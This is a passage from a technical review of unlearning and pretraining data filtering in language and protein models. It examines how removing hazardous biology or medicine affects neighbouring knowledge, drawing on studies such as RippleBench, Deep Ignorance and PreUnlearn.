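| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics: 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |

Removing law and removing economics lowered the overall MMLU score by almost the same amount. However, jurisprudence fell 34 points when law was removed, while econometrics fell four when economics was removed. This difference can't be inferred from the overall score, but it might have been predictable from the syllabuses, since jurisprudence is the theory of law and econometrics is largely statistics. Part of each drop in the overall score is intended, because the score includes the removed subjects.

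The physics row shows how a weak starting point can make a loss look small. In mathematics, Zephyr started less than ten points above guessing and lost more than half of that margin. Li and colleagues describe this change as small, which it is in points.

The choice of retain data can also hide damage to ordinary biology. Besides the general Wikipedia text they used for training, Li and colleagues assembled a retain set of ordinary biology papers. They used keywords to exclude papers on the topics of their hazardous questions, which probably removed much of the virology literature. On Yi, activations on the remaining papers stayed about as large as before, while activations on the forget set grew enormously. This suggested that ordinary biology was safe, but a retain set filtered in this way leaves out the knowledge most at risk.

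Benchmarks differ greatly in how much their forget and retain sets overlap. With WMDP and MMLU, a handful of retain subjects are close to the target and dozens are unrelated. *TOFU*, the 2024 benchmark of invented authors, tests a model on general facts about the world, real authors and the remaining invented authors, where the damage was worse than for the real ones. A method can look precise on WMDP and MMLU but clumsy on *TOFU* simply because *TOFU* has more questions about topics close to the target.

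*TOFU* also shows that removing some knowledge can damage its neighbours even when they share no facts. The biography of one invented author contains no information about another. The authors share only the style of the questions and the training run in which the model learned about them, so the damage to the remaining authors must come from overlap inside the model or from the removal method.

### Ripple curves

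Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, replace the split between forget and retain sets with a continuous measure of distance. They call the unintended effects of a change to a model its ripple effect, a term from earlier research on editing single facts. Let $c$ be a topic that a developer has tried to remove, $c'$ any other topic, and $d(c, c')$ the distance between them. The damage to $c'$ is the drop in accuracy on questions about it:

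$$\Delta(c') = \text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}$$

The ripple effect at distance $x$ is the average damage to all topics at that distance,

$$R_c(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(c') \mid d(c, c') = x\right],$$

and plotting it against $x$ gives the ripple curve. Suppose a model answers 72% of questions correctly on topics at a certain distance from anthrax, and 60% after unlearning. The curve has a height of 12 points there. A developer would like it to be high at the target and to fall quickly to zero.

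Rinberg and colleagues built the test from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to assign each question a topic. A question about how anthrax produces its toxin, for example, got the topic *Bacillus anthracis*. Many questions shared a topic, which left 584 seed topics. For each one, a search system retrieved the 1,000 most similar English Wikipedia articles. It measured similarity with a separate text-embedding model, so the distances between topics and articles did not depend on the models being tested. Claude then extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. This produced about 2.73 million entries but only 352,961 different questions, because the same article often appears near several seed topics.

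Distance can be measured by either the similarity of the representations or an article's rank in the search results. For influenza B virus, the first ten results include other influenza viruses. Other respiratory viruses, such as rhinoviruses, appear between about 50 and 100, and herd immunity and DNA sequencing appear between 250 and 500. Results beyond 500 are unrelated and include lists of films.

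The same rank can mean different degrees of closeness for different topics. Wikipedia has so many articles on influenza that the 400th-closest may still be relevant, while a topic with little coverage runs out of relevant articles before the 50th. Words with several meanings also cause errors. For example, the seventh-closest article to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about the colour orange. Rinberg and colleagues asked paid volunteers which of two articles was closer to a seed topic. The volunteers agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one article was in the first ten and the other was far away, but no more often than chance when both were distant. The ranking is therefore good enough to separate near topics from distant ones, but not to order the distant ones.

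### Eight methods compared

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using unlearned models that another group had released. The original model was about equally accurate at all distances from the unlearning target. After unlearning, accuracy was lowest near the target for all eight methods, and for nearly all of them it recovered with distance.

The recovery varied by method. The damage from ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that is ignorant of the subject, faded smoothly with distance. Gradient Difference, which combines gradient ascent with a counterweight on the retain set, caused a steep drop that persisted at all distances. TAR, which trains the model to withstand later attempts to restore the knowledge, did the same. An earlier version of *RippleBench* reports that these two methods left accuracy on the seed topics more than 25% below the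 original model's. Representation Rerouting, which sends activations for hazardous text in unrelated directions, and PB&J, which applies projections to activations, stayed close to the original model's accuracy on distant topics.

This does not make Representation Rerouting and PB&J the better methods, because the methods that suppressed the target most strongly also tended to do the most damage further from it. The earlier version found no clear winner for that reason. A fair comparison would hold the amount of forgetting constant, as a trade-off curve does. When training stops also matters. Over eight successive snapshots, RMU's accuracy declined steadily, while ELM's dropped sharply and then partly recovered. A developer who picks a snapshot only by how much the model has forgotten could end up with quite different damage.

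The curves are harder to read because Claude put the correct answer in position B or C in about 82% of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this does not affect a before-and-after comparison, because both models see the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change a model's preference for certain letters. A badly damaged model that always chose C would score 44%, and one that always chose A would score 10%. Some of the difference in scores between the most destructive methods could therefore come from which letter each damaged model tends to choose.

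The other problem is that the curve measures distance from one seed topic at a time, although each model had unlearned the whole field of hazardous biology. On average, each question appears nearly eight times in the data, at different distances from different seeds. An article on ricin may be far from influenza and still be a direct target of the unlearning. Counting it as a distant topic makes the damage seem to spread further than it does. Measuring each article's distance to its nearest seed would avoid this.

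The same mixing may explain a finding in the earlier version, which used fewer questions. In that version, a topic's inclusion in WMDP predicted forgetting better than its distance from the target did, and the damage tended to stop abruptly at the target's edge. The later version emphasises gradual recovery. If the damage fades with distance, a developer can forecast it for any medical topic from the topic's position on the curve, but if it stops at an edge, the developer mainly needs to know which side the topic is on.

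### Hazardous questions fall further than their neighbours

Rinberg and colleagues found that unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same or neighbouring topics. They call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They think current methods suppress particular phrasings but leave the underlying concept largely intact, so a developer who looks only at the WMDP score will overestimate how much knowledge unlearning has removed.

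The gap is real, but the work of Li and colleagues gives two reasons to doubt this explanation. RMU as they designed it never trains on the WMDP questions, so the model has no direct opportunity to memorise their wording. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on WMDP both before and after unlearning. Unlearning therefore also affected hazardous questions outside the benchmark, at least those written by the same experts in the same way.

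A simpler explanation is that the new questions cover different material. The WMDP questions test the sort of detail found in research papers, while the new ones test facts from an encyclopaedia article on the same organism, many of which would be harmless. A model that loses the laboratory details of anthrax but keeps the encyclopaedia facts is roughly what Li and colleagues wanted.

The source of the questions could widen the gap further. RMU's retain set was Wikipedia text, and Rinberg and colleagues drew all their questions from Wikipedia, so their test may cover knowledge that RMU was trained to protect. This would also help reconcile the gap with the collapse of virology on MMLU, whose questions come from exams. If so, the ripple curve underestimates the damage a medical student would notice. Writing questions on the same neighbouring topics from textbooks would test this directly.

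### The same curve in different models

To test whether the curves were specific to Llama, Rinberg and colleagues also ran ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and RMU on Zephyr-7B. For each method, the curves had nearly the same shape, depth near the target and rate of recovery across models. They conclude that a ripple curve depends more on the method than on the model. Including Llama, the evidence is fairly good for ELM, which was tested on four models, and weaker for RMU, which was tested on two.

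The similar damage across the four models seems to count against forecasting damage from a model's internal structure, since models with different structures would be expected to suffer differently. But these four may have similar structures. All of them learned mostly from English text, and they may represent the relation between viruses and vaccines in much the same way. Overlap inside the models could therefore cause the damage without causing any difference between them. Wybitul and colleagues instead trained models to differ in how entangled they are.

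Averaging over hundreds of topics can also hide differences in individual subjects. After RMU, Mixtral kept more than a third of its above-chance accuracy in virology, while Zephyr and Yi kept almost none. Li and colleagues tuned the method's strength separately for each model, so the difference could come from the settings rather than the models.

If the curve relating average knowledge loss to a topic's distance from the unlearning target stayed the same across model sizes, a developer could unlearn hazardous biology from a small model, measure the curve, and use it to predict the average damage to a larger model before changing it. The prediction would apply only to the same method and forget set, and so far Rinberg and colleagues have tested only one forget domain, on models of up to 34 billion parameters. The curve also would not identify which topics at a given distance the larger model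 would lose.

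## Training without a subject and what happens to its neighbours

The most direct way to measure how much other subjects depend on the forget domain is to train a reference model from scratch without it, because this avoids any damage from an unlearning method.

Let $L_B(D)$ be the loss on subject $B$ of a model trained on the data $D$. The dependence of $B$ on another subject $A$ is

$$\delta(A \to B) = L_B(D \setminus A) - L_B(D),$$

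where $D \setminus A$ is the same data without $A$. A value near zero means that a model learns $B$ just as well without $A$.

Real experiments only approximate $\delta$, because no filter deletes exactly the texts about one subject and two training runs on the same data differ slightly by chance. Each measurement also takes a full training run, so developers would prefer to measure $\delta$ on small models and extrapolate to larger ones.

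### Hazardous biology in a 6.9-billion-parameter model

In *Deep Ignorance* (ICLR 2026), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, some with text related to biological weapons and some without it. To filter out this text, they used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. A document containing two or more of these terms goes to a classifier, which decides whether to delete it.

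The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the keyword list flags. This removed 8.4% of the web documents used for most of the training, and 9.4% of the documents in a shorter final phase with more scientific papers. The weak filter treats the web documents the same way but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it deleted 5.0%. All models trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered ones repeated a little of their remaining data to reach that number, so training length can't explain any difference between the models.

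The researchers tested hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. A model can score 46% on these by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The table gives the average of the two versions, in per cent, where guessing scores about 25%. The last column averages MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

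| Filter on web text | Filter in the final phase | Hazardous biology | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 29.9 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 30.4 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 30.5 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 31.0 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

*Deep Ignorance* reports no net loss of ability outside biology, and the averages in the last column support this, though they are less precise than they look. Much of the variation comes from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, on which the filtered models scored between 0.2 and 7 points higher than the unfiltered one. Removing virology is unlikely to make a model better at this test, so differences of several points can apparently arise from chance or from small changes in the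 mix of documents. A real loss of one or two points could therefore go unnoticed.

MMLU accuracy fell by 1.7 points under the strong filter, about 9% of the model's above-chance accuracy. That is roughly 240 fewer correct answers, which is more than the number of questions in the virology subject, so if the drop is not due to chance, it extends beyond virology.

The researchers used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions to measure the harmless biology knowledge that the model should keep. They show the result as a bar in a chart, and their written conclusion covers only abilities outside biology. The two subjects together have about 450 questions, so the choice of questions alone can move a score by about two points, which would make a small loss hard to detect.

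The harmless group excludes virology and medical genetics because both overlap heavily with the hazardous questions. But unlearning with RMU damaged introductory virology more than any other subject, and neither the biology group nor the non-biology group shows whether filtering damages it less.

Another test suggests that the filtered models could still understand hazardous material. They did well on questions about a paper when they were given its abstract. But the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract, which means the test probably measures reading skill more than knowledge of biology.

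### Removing medicine one word at a time

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models they could train were too small to know much about real hazards. Before training anything, they chose biology as the adjacent domain to protect, and they measured it directly. They counted diagnosis, treatment, human physiology, virology, immunology and neurology as medicine, but not public health, psychology, or genetics and biochemistry without a medical use.

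They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, increasing the amount of data in proportion to model size. They compared document filters, which delete whole pages, with token filters, which use a classifier to rate each token based on the text before and after it, so that "virus" can count as medical in one sentence and not in another. In the milder version of token filtering, the model still receives the medical words as context, but its predictions of those words are left out of the gradient. The stricter version also replaces the words with a placeholder.

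Token filtering has an advantage over deleting whole pages because medical and non-medical text are mixed on the same pages. Only about 23% of pages contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so deleting those pages removes about one non-medical token for every medical one.

To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with increasingly strict filters, which removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. They plotted each model's loss on medical papers against its loss on biology papers, which gave a trade-off curve for each kind of filter. At any given medical loss, token filtering left a lower biology loss than document filtering. The subjects and the model design were the same, so the gap between the curves comes from deleting whole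 documents and not from entanglement of medicine with biology.

Even the better curve measures more than entanglement. In a run of the same length, masking half of all tokens leaves a model half as many predictions to learn from, so biology would suffer somewhat even if the program chose the tokens at random. Rathi and Radford also removed unrelated tokens from their test texts, using the same labelling method that they had used to train the classifier, which probably makes biology look safer than it is. If this removed the medical words from the biology papers, as it seems to have done, the biology score leaves out the passages where the subjects overlap most.

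After either kind of filtering, the largest models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Asked how adults usually get botulism, one token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media. Token filtering slightly lowered accuracy on biology questions but had no visible effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. One would expect this pattern if the damage came from overlap in subject matter, since biology is the subject closest to medicine.

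### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the effect on medicine as a slowdown in compute, the amount of calculation that training takes. The slowdown is the compute the filtered model used, divided by their estimate of the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, it was more than 7,000 with the stricter form of token filtering and about 30 with document filtering. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

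These numbers are large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows, roughly as $L = kC^{-\alpha}$ with a small exponent $\alpha$. If filtering multiplies the loss by $r$, the slowdown is

$$r^{1/\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a medical loss 56% above the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown to a loss 19% above it. Token filtering is still clearly more effective, but by less than the slowdowns suggest.

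Collateral damage can be converted to compute in the same way. With that exponent, a 1% rise in biology loss would be equivalent to training with 18% less compute. A developer who reports the effect on medicine as a slowdown but the effect on biology as a small change in loss makes the trade-off look better than it is.

The 7,000-fold figure also depends on extending a curve beyond the tested models. When data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with roughly the square of the size, so training the largest model took about 900 times as much compute as training the smallest. An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in the series. The 30-fold comparison is well within the tested range.

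### How poor labels can look like entanglement

If a filter deletes many harmless biology texts by mistake, the model will be worse at biology even if biology doesn't depend on the hazardous texts. Someone who sees only the final scores could easily conclude that the two subjects are entangled.

The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* probably made many such mistakes. Its keyword list includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine". The 44% precision given earlier for this pipeline is for the keyword list alone, and it may be even lower on web text. The list flagged 8.4% of web documents, but only 0.9% were both flagged and rated more likely hazardous than not by the classifier. If the classifier is roughly right, about eight in nine of the web documents that the strong filter deleted were harmless.

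The results contain a partial test of how much this matters. In the final phase, the weak filter restored documents that the classifier had cleared. The model then scored 44.8% on MMLU, almost equal to the unfiltered model's 44.9%, while its hazardous knowledge stayed about as low as under the strong filter. These scores suggest that deleting harmless documents caused nearly all the loss on MMLU, but differences of about a point may be chance, since the model that used the classifier in both phases lost even fewer harmless documents and scored only 43.9%.

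Rathi and Radford filtered the same data with six classifiers of different accuracy, setting each to remove exactly 20% of the tokens. More accurate classifiers generally gave a better trade-off between raising the medical loss and keeping the non-medical loss low. Since the subjects and the number of removed tokens stayed the same, the differences must come from the classifiers' labels.

A classifier can be accurate at its own task and still make a damaging filter. The document classifier scored 0.94 and the token classifier 0.89 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But the document filter did more damage to biology, because even a correctly flagged page was only half medical.

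Labelling errors distort both the numerator and the denominator of the collateral damage ratio. Suppose filtering with perfect labels raises the loss by 0.20 on the forget domain and by 0.01 on its neighbour. A difference in loss is the logarithm of a perplexity ratio, so the collateral damage ratio is 0.01/0.20 = 0.05. A poor filter deletes harmless texts, which might raise the neighbour's loss by 0.03 instead. It also misses hazardous texts, so the forget-domain loss might rise by only 0.10. The ratio is then 0.03/0.10 = 0.30, and the subjects appear six times as entangled as they do with perfect labels.

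The second kind of error can matter more than expected. When Rathi and Radford swapped labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective on medicine. Missed texts can also hide a neighbour's real dependence on the removed subject, because the model can still use those texts to learn the neighbour.

A developer could separate these causes by training one more model with only the wrongly deleted documents restored. Any remaining damage would be better evidence of overlap between the subjects.

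### Viral proteins

Labelling is much easier for proteins than for text, because databases record which organism each protein comes from. The experiments of Maiwald and colleagues therefore measure dependence more cleanly than the ones on text. The researchers trained models of five sizes, each on about 315 billion tokens. The models use the design of ESM-2, a protein model that learns by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, from the rest of the sequence. One of the filters deletes all 434,907 viral proteins, which make up 0.9% of the training data.

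The researchers tested the models on new proteins and on predicting the effects of mutations. They scored the mutation predictions by how well the model's ranking of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The table shows how removing viral proteins changed the results on viral proteins.

| Parameters | Rise in viral loss | Change in viral mutation prediction |
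|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

Loss on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 at any model size. The collateral damage ratio of the largest model is therefore at most 0.008/0.173, or about 0.05. Non-viral mutation prediction changed by less than 0.009. On a third task, predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch, the largest filtered model got 2.8 percentage points worse on viral proteins and 0.6 points better on others.

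A wider filter also deletes non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, removing 4.8% of the data in total. In the largest model, this raised viral loss by a further 0.086 and again hardly changed non-viral loss.

These averages rule out broad damage, but they could hide damage to the closest relatives of viral proteins, the same problem as with virology in MMLU. Only about 4% of non-viral proteins resemble a viral one closely enough for the wider filter to delete them. A random sample of 3,000 non-viral proteins, the number Maiwald and colleagues tested, would contain about 120 of these. If the loss on those 120 rose by 0.1, the average would rise by only 0.004, well within the observed range.

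The narrower filters provide a better test of close neighbours. Maiwald and colleagues trained 650-million-parameter models on data that excluded certain families of viruses, such as those that infect humans, but kept the others. The loss rose on the removed families and changed little on the rest. Among the remaining families, the loss rose most where there were few test proteins, so those estimates are the least reliable. Even among viruses, then, most of what the models knew about one family came from that family's own data.

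The average for viral proteins also hides large differences between virus families. Six of the 31 viral mutation tests concern retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and account for just over half of the average fall in the largest model. Predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

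ESM3-open is a protein model whose developers left many viral proteins out of its training data. According to published results, this made it much worse at predicting viral mutations and only a little worse at predicting others. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The effect of that filter is unknown because there is no unfiltered version to compare the model with.

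Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study as further evidence that filtering leaves language models' other abilities largely intact. In that study, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to find and remove documents relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Dependence in one direction

The protein models appear to learn a good deal about viruses from training on other organisms, but training on viruses seems to add almost nothing to what they learn about other organisms. Between the smallest and the largest unfiltered model, the correlation for viral mutations improved by 0.196. In the filtered models, which never trained on a viral protein, it improved by 0.071, or 36% as much. For non-viral mutations, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

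Another experiment supports this. Maiwald and colleagues further trained the largest model from the wider filter on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral tests it had not trained on rose from 0.141 to 0.214. Filtering also harmed predictions of a mutated viral protein's stability less than predictions of how well it functions. A plausible reason is that the chemistry that keeps a protein folded is the same in all organisms, while a virus's way of infecting cells is not.

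$\delta(\text{viral} \to \text{non-viral})$ is close to zero. $\delta(\text{non-viral} \to \text{viral})$ seems to be large, but this is an inference, because nobody in these experiments trained a model without non-viral proteins. Quantity alone could explain much of the asymmetry, since non-viral proteins outnumber viral ones by more than 100 to 1, and a model that lost 99% of its training data would be worse at almost everything. A fairer test would leave about 435,000 proteins from one group of bacteria out of the training data and check whether the model got worse at viruses.

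The imbalance matters to developers whatever its cause, because hazardous subjects are usually small compared with their neighbours. Removing a small, specialised subject should do little damage to the general subject around it. Damage is more likely when the forget domain is defined broadly. For instance, Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine includes human physiology, which many parts of biology probably draw on.

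The same asymmetry makes removal less complete, because a model can still learn part of the removed subject from its neighbours. This may be one reason the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still answered 34% to 37% of the hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly, though missed documents and clever guessing could also explain those scores. Similarly, the image generators trained without explicit pictures could still produce some nudity.

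How much a model can learn about a removed subject from neighbouring material probably depends on the kind of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise scientific facts because these come from a small share of the training documents. It predicts that filtering will work less well against tendencies such as toxic language, which don't require precise knowledge.

As with the erased image concepts, a single distance between two subjects can't represent dependence that runs mostly one way.

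### Predicting a large run from small ones

Few developers can afford to repeat a full training run for every filter they consider. One 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days to train on 128 high-end graphics processors, and the contract for all the project's training runs came to $476,000. A trial with a model one-twentieth the size, trained on one-twentieth of the data, takes one four-hundredth of the compute, so twenty such trials would add only 5% to the compute needed for the full run.

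In the basic procedure, the developer trains two models at each of several sizes, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and measures the gap in loss between them on the forget domain and on each neighbour. The developer then plots each gap against the logarithm of model size and extends the line to the size of the planned model.

The protein results show that extrapolating from smaller models can work. A straight line through the viral gaps at 150 and 650 million parameters predicts a gap of about 0.178 at 3 billion, and the measured gap was 0.173. For mutation prediction, the same calculation gives a fall of 0.119, and the measured fall was 0.124. Some of this accuracy may be luck, since a line fits any two points exactly and each point comes from one pair of training runs.

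Extrapolating from trial models fails when they are too small. A line through the gaps at 8 and 35 million parameters predicts a gap of only 0.058 at 3 billion, a third of the true value. Mutation prediction showed no effect at those sizes. Small models do poorly on viruses whether or not they train on them, so filtering out the virus data makes little difference. For the same reason, finding no damage to a neighbouring subject in a very small model is weak evidence that a larger model would be undamaged. The trial model has to be good enough at both subjects for a dependence between them to show up.

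The gap on the forget domain grew with model size in every series. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine with both kinds of filter, and Maiwald and colleagues note that Roland and colleagues found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. The trend might not continue indefinitely. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn the subject from the few examples the filter misses.

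The gap on neighbouring subjects could grow or shrink as models get larger. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may cope better with losing harmless texts that a filter deleted by mistake. Rathi and Radford found that, as models grew, very strict filters came closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low non-medical loss, although these filters made the models worse overall. But larger models may also pick up subtler connections between subjects, so any real dependence of one subject on another could grow. In the protein models, non-viral loss did not increase with size up to 3 billion parameters. A developer filtering out medicine would have to check the trend for biology at several model sizes.

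The length of the trial matters too. In the 650-million-parameter protein model, the viral gap on one test set grew from 0.038 after 25,000 training steps to 0.107 after 150,000, so a trial that stopped at 25,000 steps would have underestimated it by nearly two-thirds. Continuing to train an existing model without the subject is not a good shortcut either. When Rathi and Radford turned on their filter only after 40% of training, it was about ten times less effective on medicine.

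Small trials also measure loss, while a developer wants to know how many biology questions the final model will get wrong. Rathi and Radford could not use exams on models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters, because even the unfiltered ones did too badly. A developer can instead use compute to estimate exam scores from loss. Suppose that, at every size tested, the filtered models have the same loss on biology as unfiltered models trained with 10% less compute. The full-sized filtered model should then score about as well on a biology exam as an unfiltered model trained with 10% less compute, and the developer can estimate that score from earlier models.

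This assumes that loss on biology texts and exam accuracy have the same relationship with and without filtering. They may not, since perplexity rose far more than accuracy fell in the unlearning experiments of Su and colleagues. Filtering may change the relationship less than unlearning does, because it doesn't alter a finished model, but the developer should test this on at least one model large enough to take the exam.

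A trial run also tests only one definition of the forget domain. A developer who wants to compare ten definitions at three model sizes must train thirty filtered models and three unfiltered ones, plus repeat runs to measure chance variation. Each definition needs its own filter, and a poor filter can make a separable subject look entangled.

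## Forecasting damage from the text alone

Training even small trial models takes a lot of computing when a developer has many candidate forget sets to compare. A program can compare the texts themselves with far less computing, before anyone trains or changes a model. The simplest forecast of this kind is based on the assumption that the closer a set of harmless texts is to the forget set, the more the model's performance on those texts will drop.

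### Turning text into distances

An embedding model is a small network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It is separate from the model that the developer wants to change. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

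The embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) point in similar directions and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. The embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers instead of two.

To compare two sets of passages, researchers average the embeddings in each set to get its centroid. The distance between the two centroids shows roughly how far apart the sets are, but averaging discards a lot of information. If half of a forget set is about anthrax and half is about computer viruses, its centroid lies between the two and may be close to a subject that appears in neither half.

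A very simple model shows why closeness might predict damage. A linear model's prediction for an example $x$ is $\theta \cdot x$, the sum of the example's features, each multiplied by a parameter. One step of gradient ascent on a deleted example $x_f$ moves $\theta$ some distance $s$ along $x_f$, so the prediction for $x$ changes by

$$s\,(x_f \cdot x).$$

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compares unlearned linear models with reference models. When one example is deleted and all examples have the same length, the gap between the two models on another example depends on its cosine similarity to the deleted one. The gap is large for examples that point the same way as the deleted one and zero for those at right angles to it.

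Language models are not linear, and the result concerns the features a model itself uses, which an outside embedding model can only approximate. Still, experiments on language models mostly agree with the result. In *GONE* (2026), the probability of a correct answer after unlearning was 10% lower for the retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones than for the least similar. In the ripple curves of Rinberg and colleagues, performance generally recovers with distance from the forgotten facts.

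### Removing a hundred sets of Wikipedia passages

In *PreUnlearn*, published in June 2026, Su and colleagues tested whether such distances can predict damage before unlearning. They split a collection of Wikipedia articles into passages and converted each passage into an embedding of 384 numbers. They then used a clustering program to group the embeddings into ten topics, and discarded the passages that fitted no group. From the rest they drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages, ten sets from each topic.

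Each forget set was removed from fresh copies of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three methods separately. Gradient ascent, run without retain data, trains the model to make the forget text less likely. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) does the same, but its push weakens as the model moves further from the original. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a version of its own earlier predictions in which the unwanted tokens have lower scores.

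Every altered model then took the same test, which covered passages from all ten topics. As noted earlier, gradient ascent raised Llama's perplexity 5.20-fold on the forget set, 3.80-fold on the same topic and 2.42-fold on the other nine. The damage followed the same order for every combination of model and method, but its size varied widely. Gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set 12.85-fold, while NPO and UNDIAL raised it only 1.05- to 1.65-fold on either model.

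The damage depended on the topics themselves as well as the distance between them. Removing some topics damaged a wider range of other topics, and some topics were damaged more than others whichever one was removed. The oboe and the bell cote showed similar patterns in the image experiments.

The effect of the choice of forget set is less clear for Llama with gradient ascent. Su and colleagues report a 2.15-fold spread between the most and least damaging sets, but they also give 2.15 as the ratio of 5.20 to 2.42, which is a different quantity. One of the two 2.15 figures may be a copying error.

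To check whether higher perplexity meant lost knowledge, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions based on the passages and tested Llama on them before and after gradient ascent.

| Passages the questions came from | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
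| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

Accuracy fell more where perplexity rose more. However, it fell only 0.7 points more on the same topic than on unrelated topics, so perplexity separates near from distant topics much more clearly than accuracy does.

### Working out the collateral damage ratio

Su and colleagues did not try to predict perplexity directly. They predicted the collateral damage ratio, which compares the damage to an evaluation set with the damage to the forget set. For Llama with gradient ascent, the averages give

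$$\rho_{\text{same topic}} = \frac{\ln 3.80}{\ln 5.20} \approx 0.81, \qquad \rho_{\text{other topics}} = \frac{\ln 2.42}{\ln 5.20} \approx 0.54.$$

Gradient ascent was not very selective. The loss on other passages about the same topic rose about four-fifths as much as the loss on the forget set, and the loss on unrelated topics rose more than half as much. These figures are approximate because they are ratios of averages, which differ from the average of the individual sets' ratios.

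The ratio is much lower when it is based on answer accuracy instead of perplexity. Same-topic accuracy fell 39% as much as accuracy on the forget set (3.6/9.3), and accuracy on other topics fell 31% as much. The perplexity ratios in the table correspond to 78% and 52%. A developer who used them to estimate lost answers would have overestimated the collateral damage here.

The ratio also becomes unstable when unlearning is weak, because the denominator is close to zero. For example, if perplexity on the forget set rises by only 5%, the ratio is 0.41 when perplexity on a neighbour rises by 2% and 0.61 when it rises by 3%. A small measurement error can therefore look like a large difference in entanglement.

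### Predicting the ratio for a new topic

Su and colleagues calculated 80 features from the text and its embeddings for each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set. Some measure a property of one set, such as the length of its passages or how similar they are to one another. Others measure a relationship between the two sets, such as the distance between their centroids. None uses gradients or measurements made after unlearning.

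They then trained three kinds of regressors, programs that learn to predict a number from features. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum of the features and penalises large weights. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

To test the regressors on unfamiliar topics, Su and colleagues set one topic aside completely and worked with the other nine. They trained the regressors on the forget sets from eight topics, predicted the damage from the ninth topic's forget sets, and repeated this until each topic had been left out once. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio the predictions explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

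| Model and method | Nine topics left out in turn, best regressor | Reserved topic, same regressor | Reserved topic, best regressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

A developer has to choose a regressor before knowing the damage, so the middle column of results is the most realistic. In that column, the forecasts explained over 80% of the variation in damage for UNDIAL, but only 50% to 57% for gradient ascent and NPO. These figures come from a single reserved topic and ten forget sets, so they could change considerably for another topic.

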